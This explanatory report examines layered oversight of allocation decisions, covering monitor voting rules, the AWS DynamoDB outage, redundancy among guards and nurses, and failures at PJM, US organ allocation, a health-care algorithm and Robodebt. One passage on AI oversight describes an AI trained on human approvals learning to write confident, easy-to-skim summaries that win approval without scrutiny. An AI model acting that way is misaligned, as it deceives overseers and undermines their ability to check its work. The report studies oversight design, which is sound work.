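In the first two rows, one bad record determines three of the five votes. Under the two-source rule, the payroll monitors can neither approve a grant alone nor block one that the other two approve. In Zanolini's tests on payment approvals, a rule based on sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule based on votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

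Five monitors are enough because the city has listed which ones might fail together. The list has three entries, which are the payroll monitors as a group, the bank monitor and the employer monitor. If the city counted only how many monitors might fail, it would have to prepare for any three failures and would need seven monitors under the 2f + 1 rule. A reliable rule can exist only if no two entries together include every monitor. Otherwise, the monitors in one entry could wrongly pass a bad grant while those in the other correctly flagged it, and the same verdicts could come from a good grant that the second group wrongly flagged. No rule could get both cases right. Here, any two entries cover at most four of the five monitors, so at least one monitor outside both would judge correctly in either case, and its verdict would distinguish the bad grant from the good one.

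The older formulas are special cases. If any f of n monitors may fail, two groups of f can't include every monitor when n is at least 2f + 1. If monitors exchange unsigned messages and a faulty one may send different versions, no three groups that could each fail must together include every monitor, so n must be at least 3f + 1. The city's five monitors don't meet that stricter condition, so their verdicts should go to a single payment system.

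The five monitors may not be enough if the bank and employer monitors run on the same AI model. The list then needs another entry for that pair, and this entry and the payroll group together include all five monitors. Suppose the three payroll monitors flag a grant and the other two pass it. Either the payroll record or the shared model is wrong, and the city can't tell which from the verdicts. As with the ring, the city has two possible explanations, and it needs a monitor outside both groups, such as a caseworker who visits the household. Buying the two models from different companies may not solve this, because AI judges from different companies make many of the same errors.

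### The price of counting sources

A source rule protects only against the failures on its list, and its details matter. Suppose that each of the five monitors misses 10% of wrong grants, and that the city makes 100 wrong grants a month. The city could count payroll as approving when any one of its three monitors passes a grant, or only when at least two do. The table compares the rules when all misses are independent, and when a false payroll record also makes all three payroll monitors pass five of the 100 wrong grants:

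| Rule for paying a grant | Wrong grants paid, independent misses | Wrong grants paid, five false payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five monitors | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Two sources, with any payroll monitor enough for payroll | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Two sources, with two payroll monitors needed for payroll | 1.5 | 2.4 |

If any one payroll monitor's approval counts as approval for the whole payroll source, each extra payroll monitor adds another chance of a mistaken approval. The city should therefore combine the payroll monitors' votes into one result before counting results across sources.

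With that correction, the two-source rule still allows slightly more wrong grants than a simple majority when all misses are independent, because it gives three monitors the combined weight of one. It does better than the simple majority once false payroll records affect more than about 0.8% of wrong grants.

The pattern is similar for correct grants. If each monitor independently flags 2% of the 9,900 correct grants, the majority rule holds about one of them a month and the corrected two-source rule about four. If out-of-date payroll records also made all three payroll monitors flag 1% of correct grants, the majority rule would hold about 100 a month and the two-source rule about eight.

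## When do the checks themselves do damage?

Monitors that can hold or release a grant under the voting and source rules can cause harm themselves, and several together can cause harm that none would cause alone. This happened in October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other businesses.

### How a clean-up deleted the plan in use

The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to DynamoDB, software first looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. These directory entries need constant updating because DynamoDB's traffic goes through a large, changing fleet of load balancers, which spread requests across servers.

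AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company had divided this work between two programs. The Planner watched the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan for sharing traffic among them. Three copies of the Enactor ran independently in separate zones, so that if one broke down, the others could carry on. Each picked up the latest plan and copied it into the directory.

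Late on 19 October, two Enactors collided:

1. A slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so the Enactor began updating the addresses one by one, with unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. A fast Enactor applied one of these to every address and then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
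4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for northern Virginia and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked only once, at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use.

The directory entry was now empty, so software that needed to look up the address could no longer connect. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying further plans, so the spare copies could not repair the damage. Engineers restored the entries manually just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

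Alone, the overwriting or the deletion might have done little harm. An old plan might have distributed traffic badly, but it still contained addresses, and deleting an unused plan has no effect. The collision also required two Enactors, so the copies AWS had added to protect against the failure of one also created a new way for the service to fail.

### Health checks that removed healthy servers

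After engineers restored DynamoDB, AWS had a backlog of network settings to send to newly started servers. A separate system ran health checks on the Network Load Balancer, another AWS service for spreading traffic, and removed anything that failed from service. It began using new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. As a result, some checks on working equipment failed, then passed, then failed again, so the system repeatedly removed working capacity and restored it.

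This switching put more load on the health-check system, which slowed down. The delays triggered an automatic move of traffic away from whole zones, which removed still more capacity and left some applications without enough to handle their traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers restored all the healthy capacity by stopping the health checks from triggering these automatic moves.

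AWS also describes a smaller failure that night. Its support website checked an account-data system, and engineers had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond successfully. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A city that plans only for a monitor that returns no verdict could make the same mistake, because a broken monitor may keep returning wrong ones.

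AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a move. HMRC's weekly cap on enquiries is a similar limit.

A daily limit on automatic holds can also reveal a faulty monitor. Suppose the city automatically holds decisions that all three of its monitors flag, about 73 a month, or between three and four per working day. If these cases arrive at random, more than ten will arrive on the same day about once in six years. The city could stop automatic holds after ten in a day and call an engineer. If a broken payroll feed then made hundreds of households look ineligible, only ten would have their grants held. But the limit would also let a real wave of fraud through until someone raised it.

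### Old information and monitors that undo each other's work

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran, but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. The city could have the same problem with a queue of suspensions. On Monday a monitor finds that a household's recorded income is £2,300 a month, above the £2,000 limit, and requests a suspension. On Tuesday a caseworker corrects the income to £1,700. On Friday the payment system reaches the request and suspends the grant.

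To prevent this, the monitor can send the payment system the version number of the file it read, say version 14. The payment system then suspends the grant only if the file is still at version 14. It checks the version and suspends the grant in a single step, so that nobody can change the file in between. After Tuesday's correction the file is at version 15, so the monitor has to read it again. This does not protect against changes in the household's life that nobody has recorded.

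Monitors can also undo each other's work indefinitely. Suppose monitor A suspends a grant whenever payroll shows income above the limit, and monitor B restores it whenever bank statements show income below the limit. If payroll still lists a job that has ended, A suspends the grant on Monday, B restores it on Tuesday, and A suspends it again on Wednesday. Both monitors are following their rules, but the household doesn't know whether it can pay the rent. The city could avoid this by combining the monitors' verdicts before anyone acts on them. It could also send a case to a caseworker after the first reversal and keep paying the grant until the caseworker decides.

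Even one monitor can repeatedly suspend and restore a grant if it keeps rechecking eligibility. With a 2% chance of a mistaken flag each week, an eligible household has a 65% chance of at least one suspension in a year (1 − 0.98⁵²). If the city waits for flags in two successive weeks before suspending a grant, the chance falls to about 2%. But these figures assume that mistakes in different weeks are independent, and an out-of-date payroll record would produce the same mistaken flag both times.

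An alarm can also make the original problem worse, as the health checks did. As more grants are suspended, more households will phone the city. Caseworkers who answer the calls then have less time for the reviews that would lift mistaken suspensions, so those suspensions last longer.

### Limits on what a monitor may do

How much harm a mistaken monitor does depends on its powers:

| Power | Example | Effect if the monitor is wrong | What it takes to undo |
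|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Adds a note to the audit file | None at first, though a later monitor may treat the note as evidence | Correcting the note |
| Pause | Suspends a grant | The household misses payments until someone lifts the suspension | Lifting it and paying the arrears |
| Reverse | Turns a grant into a refusal | The household gets nothing unless it appeals | A new decision, which may come after an eviction |
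| Replace | Gives the household's flat to another family | One household loses its home and another moves in | Moving out a family that did nothing wrong |

A monitor that replaces decisions is a second allocator and needs its own monitors. The table applies to people as well as programs. Gaube and colleagues consider human oversight effective only if it also reduces the risks that human intervention introduces.

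The city can make suspensions less dangerous by giving them an expiry date. If every suspension lapsed after ten days unless a caseworker renewed it, households caught in a backlog of reviews would start receiving payments again. At 50 suspensions a week, about 70 households would be without a grant at any time, compared with 650 after 13 weeks of stalled reviews if suspensions didn't expire. Some ineligible households would also start receiving payments again.

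### When stopping is not safe

Engineers often design machines to enter a safe state when something fails. For example, a train that loses its signal stops, because a stationary train is usually safer than a moving one. But whether stopping is safe depends on whose harm is considered. When the UK's flight-planning system shut itself down in 2023, it kept bad data away from controllers but stranded passengers. Stopping a grant protects the budget, but an eligible household can lose its home as a result.

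Suppose a grant pays £200 a week, and 59% of the households under suspicion are eligible, as in HMRC's first rollout. Suppose also that the city can recover half of what it pays to ineligible households. Continuing to pay during an enquiry costs the city an average of £41 a week per household (0.41 × £100). Stopping the payment costs less overall only if a week's delay does an eligible household less than about £70 worth of harm. A week without £200 of rent money could easily do more harm than that, even if the city pays the arrears later.

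The harm may not appear in the accounts of the body that stops the payment. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC estimated a return of 14 to 1 on its Child Benefit intervention, while the government usually expects 3 to 1 from work on fraud and error. This ratio compares savings with spending, so it leaves out the weeks a family went without its benefit.

Treating a stopped payment as safe also affects how officials interpret a claimant's silence. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that by January HMRC had judged 1,109 of the claimants non-compliant. Another 5,600 had not responded to letters, calls or other contact, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Some probably had left, but others may have given up on the long form or never received the letter.

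No single default suits every case. The city could keep paying an existing grant for a fixed period while a caseworker investigates. It could briefly delay a new grant, but a family with nowhere to sleep tonight can't wait. Another option, suggested by AWS's failure, is to keep the last arrangement known to work until a new one has passed its checks.

### How another guard can reduce security

People, unlike programs, may relax when they know that others are checking too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

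An extra component can bring a new way for everything to fail. In passages quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*, Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on 10% of flights, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and the aircraft can fly on one. Each engine then has a 4% chance of destroying the aircraft and a 6% chance of merely stopping. With two engines, the aircraft is lost if either one fails destructively (1 − 0.96², or 7.84%) or if both merely stop (0.06², or 0.36%):

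| Engines | Flights that end in a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% |

In the beta-factor model, an extra monitor can be useless but never harmful. In the engine example, each extra engine adds its own 4% risk, and beyond two engines the added risk outweighs the benefit. A guard who secretly works for the attackers also adds risk, as does a monitor that can wrongly suspend grants.

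Sagan's second reason is *social shirking*, where people put in less effort because they expect others to make up for it. The third is *overcompensation*, where people take more risks because they feel protected. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the two rubber rings, a primary and a backup, that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer had at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup, which the cold had weakened along with the primary. This is one of several interpretations, and others blame pressure to launch or procedures that had gradually made known risks seem acceptable.

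A fourth reason, from Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), is that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs. People prop locked doors open and write down long passwords. If every urgent grant needed a second approval, caseworkers who cared about homeless families might start sharing a login.

How much any of this matters depends on its strength, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that nobody had published data on it. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective, and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn changed the assumption so that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If at least one guard has to succeed, and the guards otherwise act independently, the whole force has these chances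 of success:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% (Bunn) | Each loses 5% (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered a proportional loss more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and the people who run them evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the rest useless. More guards can also make each one more effective. A site with more guards can require that nobody handles anything critical alone, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away.

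In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltration of the guard force was the only one that reduced security on its own. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the effect of infiltration. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard would remain 55% effective even in a very large force, which ruled out the collapse in Sagan's version. To settle the matter, Bunn recommended measuring how forces of different sizes perform in mock attacks.

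### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have come closer to such a test. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers can plant errors to see how many the nurses catch. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, ran simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared medicines in pairs, with one nurse checking some sets and both separately checking others. One nurse caught 66.3% of the errors and two caught 77.7%.

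The second check therefore helped, but less than an independent one would have. If a single nurse misses 33.7% of errors, two independent nurses would both miss 11.4%, but these pairs missed 22.3%. By the measure Yang applied to AI monitors, two nurses were equivalent to about 1.4 independent layers, similar to the result for two AI judges.

Shirking seems to explain part of the shortfall. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an article about the trial, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to spot an error when they worked in pairs than when they checked alone. That figure describes each nurse's own performance, so a pair could still catch more errors than one nurse alone. If both nurses lost 10%, independent checks would have caught about 84% of errors instead of 89%. That drop would account for nearly half of the gap, and the rest may come from errors that were hard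 for both nurses to spot.

The benefit also depended on experience. Detection rose from 63.2% with one checker to 82.5% with two among nurses with at least five years of practice, but went from 73.0% to 67.0% among less experienced nurses, a difference that could be chance. These nurses caught 26% more errors when they were the only checker than when they checked first and knew a colleague would follow. Two separate checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

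Other studies also favour double-checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one, although many still went undetected. A NursingCenter literature review (2019) cites a study in which double-checks were better at detecting the wrong vial, but their advantage on complex weight-based doses was not statistically significant. A second check may therefore help more with some kinds of error than with others.

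An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. That is a 29% reduction, or 0.86 fewer errors per 1,000 medicines. According to Westbrook, a second check takes six to nine minutes. At that rate, preventing one error would take about 115 to 175 hours of nurses' time, which could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose but wasteful for a skin cream.

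On real wards, the second check is rarely independent. Westbrook describes an observational study of more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital whose policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of them. Only 1% of checks were independent, and in 93% the nurses shared information as they went. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less serious errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check stopped none of the 29 errors it could still have caught. In 14 of these, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

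Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and leave the choice to nurses. One American children's intensive care unit ended the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. But the trial's result for experienced nurses suggests that a properly independent check still has value where an error would be serious. For the city, a log entry showing that two caseworkers approved a refusal is weak evidence that both examined it.

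### People who see the machine's answer first

A caseworker who sees the AI's verdict before reading the file is in much the same position as a nurse who hears the dose before checking it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which seeing a computer's risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened racial disparities, because people anchored on the score. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

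Suppose an AI monitor passes 10 of the city's 100 wrong decisions each month, and a caseworker who reads those files without seeing the verdicts misses 20% of them. Two wrong decisions then get past both. If the caseworker sees the "pass" verdict and half the time accepts it without reading further, six get past both (10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). The caseworker is as skilled as before, but the second check is now much less independent of the first.

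Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle. People who approve one request after another also stop paying close attention. If developers then train the AI on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easy-to-skim summaries that win approval without scrutiny.

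They set out several conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need enough expertise to judge the work, and they should keep practising it without AI. They should not benefit from approving it, and their employer should reward careful review over speed. Breaks and rotation between tasks protect their attention. Before a consequential action, the system should make them verify something specific, and they should record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

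Theirs is a position paper and does not test these measures together. It also answers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, but an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the person must keep track of. Better explanations could help, but they can also be wrong, and they can anchor a reviewer as firmly as a score does.

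Some of the remedies have side effects. An employer can watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, which may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adjust to whatever the employer measures. For example, a caseworker could leave each file open for ten minutes whether or not they read it.

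In the city, having caseworkers record a view before seeing the verdicts would also conflict with reading the most heavily flagged files first. Even with the verdicts hidden, a caseworker would soon learn that the files at the top of the queue are the suspicious ones. The city could mix in files that no monitor had flagged, but each would take ten minutes away from the cases most likely to be wrong.

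## How has layered oversight of real allocation systems worked?

A monitor that flags a wrong decision helps only if someone then corrects it. In Australia's welfare system and the US transplant system, the people checking decisions noticed serious problems about three years before anyone forced a change. In a US health-care programme, every layer of oversight missed a problem that outside researchers later found, and the company responsible then helped correct it. A US electricity market has both an automatic check that acts within minutes and a monitor that can only make recommendations.

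### Electricity: a test before the fact and a finding after it

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. Every few minutes, its software calculates the cheapest combination of power plants that can meet demand without overloading a transmission line. It also sets the price of electricity at each point on the grid.

PJM's own software checks the plants' offers. A separate company, Monitoring Analytics, is the independent market monitor. According to its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the monitor looks for rule-breaking, manipulation and flaws in the rules themselves. It reports to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), state regulators, PJM and the companies that trade in the market. FERC approves the market's rules and can penalise those who break them.

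One automatic test deals with local monopolies. When a line reaches its limit, only certain plants can relieve it, and their owners could demand almost any price. For each owner, the *three pivotal supplier test* removes that owner's capacity and the capacity of the two largest other owners, then checks whether the remaining plants could meet the need. Suppose PJM needs 55 megawatts of relief, and five owners could supply 80, 50, 40, 30 and 20:

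| Owner tested | Other owners removed | Megawatts left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 and 40 | 50 | Fails |
| 50 | 80 and 40 | 50 | Fails |
| 40 | 80 and 50 | 50 | Fails |
| 30 | 80 and 50 | 60 | Passes |
| 20 | 80 and 50 | 70 | Passes |

If an owner fails the test of whether it has the power to raise prices, PJM can replace its asking price with an offer based on the plant's costs. The test also catches owners who have that power but don't intend to use it. Such a false alarm does limited harm because the owner still recovers its costs. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) explains that PJM's rules also require the monitor to report every year on how well these limits on offers work, so one layer of oversight regularly checks another layer's test.

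The monitor's finding concerned a different part of the software. When no affordable combination of plants can keep a line within its limit, the software lets the flow exceed the limit and applies a *transmission constraint penalty factor*, which raises the price of electricity. The default factor is $2,000 per megawatt-hour. If PJM enters a limit below the line's actual rating, the penalty can apply even when the flow is below that rating.

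In August, Monitoring Analytics (2026) reported that PJM applied the penalties incorrectly about 94% of the time when they resulted from these reduced limits. Penalties of all kinds added $14.75 per megawatt-hour to the average price in the first half of 2026, up from $5.32 a year earlier, and accounted for 45% of the price increase. The 94% error rate applies only to penalties that resulted from reduced limits, not to the full $14.75.

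A program that compared each flow with the limit in the software would have missed the problem, which was the limit itself. The monitor found it by examining where the limits came from. But its report came almost two months after the half-year it covered, and the monitor could only recommend that PJM stop reducing limits without significant supporting analysis.

PJM and the monitor can also disagree for a long time. After a winter storm in December 2022, PJM worried that it was close to violating a reliability standard. In 2023 it changed a manual so that it could schedule extra reserves "on a temporary basis". In April 2026, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) still listed the matter among current issues and criticized PJM for making the change unilaterally. PJM had a serious reason for the change, and the monitor isn't necessarily always right. But somebody has to settle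 such disputes, and publishing a finding doesn't settle them.

### Organs that go to patients further down the list

For every organ from a deceased donor in the United States, a computer ranks the possible recipients by medical urgency, distance and other factors. A regional organ procurement organisation (OPO) then offers the organ to the patients' hospitals in that order. Skipping patients when the rules don't allow it is called *allocation out of sequence*.

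About one in 45 transplanted organs went out of sequence in 2018, and nearly one in five did in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below the patient on the list who should have received it.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national list, had several layers of oversight. It describes them in two letters to its regulator, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA):

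| Layer | What it could see |
|---|---|
| Analysts at the network's contractor | Records of every organ from a deceased donor that led to a transplant, after the event |
| Peer-review committee | Case files from the analysts, with about a third of OPOs reviewed at each of three meetings a year, and national trends |
| Network's board | The committee's reports, twice a year |
| HRSA | The committee's work, through representatives who sat on it, and data on request |
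| Patients | Nothing from the network about being skipped, though a hospital might tell them |

A program can detect a broken priority order by comparing ranks, and here the analysts did detect one. In a September letter, OPTN (2024) told HRSA that in February 2022 the committee had received a presentation on the rise. The committee set up a subcommittee, which met six times by January 2024 and then paused its work while others defined a "late decline" and looked for faster ways to place kidneys that few hospitals wanted. The committee also reported the problem to the board four times between December 2022 and June 2024.

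The reviews of individual cases changed little. In July 2024, the committee examined 40 out-of-sequence cases from one OPO and closed them all without further action because it concluded that the OPO had done what was necessary to keep the organs from going unused. Someone had complained about three other cases from the same OPO, but the complaint never reached the committee, and the three cases weren't in the random half of each OPO's cases that the committee normally reviews.

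OPTN (2024) reported in a December letter that its action against members over five years came to ten notices of non-compliance. In 2024 alone, 4,595 kidney transplants took place out of sequence, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*.

One argument for skipping patients is that a kidney deteriorates while an organ procurement organization (OPO) works down a list of hospitals that keep refusing it, when someone further down might accept it at once. OPTN's plan for correcting the problem (2025) cites research finding that the OPOs that skip most often also handle more low-quality kidneys, which fits this explanation.

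The paired-kidney study, however, suggests that some kidneys transplanted out of sequence might have found recipients in the normal order. It implies a total of 11,289 out-of-sequence kidney transplants over the study period. For 4,313 of them (38%), the same donor's other kidney went to another patient in the normal order, and this group grew fastest, about 17-fold. But two kidneys from one donor can differ in anatomy or damage, so some of these decisions may still have saved an organ.

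HRSA objected to the committee's interpretation of the rules as well as to the numbers. In a directive of 21 February, HRSA (2025) found "potentially widespread non-compliance". Federal rules allow a hospital to give an organ to another suitable patient if the organ would otherwise go to waste. HRSA said that this exception applies only to hospitals that already have the organ, not to OPOs, and that each use needs a reason specific to that organ. The committee had therefore been closing cases on grounds that its regulator did not accept, and adding reviewers who shared its interpretation would not have prevented this.

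The records also had gaps. The network told HRSA that it was difficult or impossible to track first offers made by phone or text message. The network also did not actively monitor late changes to biopsy results. OPOs had 30 days to complete each allocation record, so the times in it were unreliable. OPOs could also explain a skipped patient with the code "other, specify".

Some entries in the allocation record were misleading. In a December letter, HRSA (2025) described cases in which a hospital accepted an organ for one patient and then gave it to a backup candidate. The organ procurement organization typically changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no". A monitor that relied on the final record would see a refusal, although the hospital had accepted the organ for that patient.

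After the directive, the network and HRSA agreed on a definition for counting out-of-sequence allocations but still disagreed about the law. In June, HRSA (2025) noted the network's position that some of these allocations were consistent with policy and repeated its own view that the waste exception didn't cover OPOs. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that the government launched a dashboard to track out-of-sequence transplants on 27 August 2025. According to HRSA's *September 2025 Update* (2025), it also set up a working group that could propose new policies.

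HRSA had seen early signs of better compliance by May 2025, but the network's board was still receiving progress reports from the working group in April 2026 (HRSA, 2026). By then the network had also begun to change the ranking itself. That spring, HRSA (2026) announced a new lung score intended to reduce the distance that lungs travel.

Patient groups had opposed this correction. In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and others argued that the problem had largely resolved itself for lungs. They cited modelling for the network's lung committee. They said it showed that giving less weight to blood type and short stature would increase deaths among hard-to-match patients. If they are right, a change meant to make hospitals follow the ranking has made the ranking worse for those patients.

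### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and the software referred the rest of the top 45% to their doctors.

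The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the health systems treated this as a prediction of need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and less trust in doctors. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

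Checks based on costs could not detect this. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the predictions appeared fair. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. In effect, the developer and its outside evaluators had both checked the software against cost, which was the wrong measure.

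Outside researchers usually see only an algorithm's results, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

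Doctors could have corrected some of this, because they had the patients' records and decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. Doctors therefore achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement, and that could be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected who could join, so the comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' judgement.

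To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data and compared the 3% of patients each one ranked highest:

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
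| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three would look reasonable in an ordinary accuracy test, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. At the same risk scores, Black patients in the developer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients under the original version and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. This test used existing data, so it doesn't show how many patients later received better care. Correcting the scores was fairly simple once somebody had compared them with the right outcome, but by then the paper's earliest data were about six years old.

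The city's housing scheme could have the same fault. If it predicted need from past spending on homelessness services, it would underestimate the needs of households that had never managed to get help.

### Robodebt: objections that did not stop the scheme

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the scheme spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights.

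Suppose someone earned nothing for 13 fortnights while receiving benefits, then stopped claiming and worked for the rest of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight. The tax record shows A$26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have had an income while claiming benefits. Unless they could produce evidence of their earnings in each fortnight, sometimes from years earlier, the department could demand that they repay money they had been entitled to.

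Lawyers, tribunal members and ombudsman staff were all in a position to object:

| Layer | What it could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers | The proposal and the legislation, before launch | Their initial advice was that the scheme did not comply with the law |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | The evidence and law in each appeal | From 2016 it decided a series of cases against the government |
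| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Complaints and information from the departments | It investigated, but did not stop the scheme |
| Federal Court | The legality of the debts | The scheme's use of averaging alone ended in 2019, when the court found it unlawful |

The dates of the legal advice and the tribunal decisions come from *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, in which the minister Bill Shorten summarised the findings of a public inquiry set up by the later government. Shorten's party was in opposition when the scheme ran. The scheme was also under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the department persisted until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA.

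The tribunal's decisions could cancel the debt of the person who appealed, but they could not make the department stop averaging everyone else's income. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Appealing to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, so by not appealing, the department avoided both publicity and a higher-level ruling.

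Some objections didn't reach the people who should have considered them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted never reading an important 2017 tribunal decision that found robodebts could not be legally enforced.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted part of its report to checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing, namely the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner. Passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia also describe dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The ombudsman's problem therefore differed from the tribunal's, because an outside monitor that relies on an agency for information can reach the wrong conclusion if the agency conceals something.

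The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission recommended that officials flag to the department any tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the tribunal publish its social security decisions. The government accepted, in full or in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted.

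### Why detection did not lead to correction

The layers performed very differently at finding problems and at getting them corrected:

| Case | Who found the problem, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity penalties | The market monitor, in a report on the previous half-year | A recommendation to PJM |
| Organs out of sequence | The network's analysts, by February 2022, after a rise that began in 2019 | Three years of committee work before HRSA's directive |
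| Health-care algorithm | Outside researchers, who published in 2019 using data from 2013 to 2015 | The developer confirmed the finding and tested a correction |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers before launch, and the tribunal from 2016 | The department continued until November 2019 |

The health-care algorithm was the only one of these cases where the main failure was in detection. More monitors might have helped there, but only if they had compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health. Another tribunal would have added little to the objections the Australian department already had.

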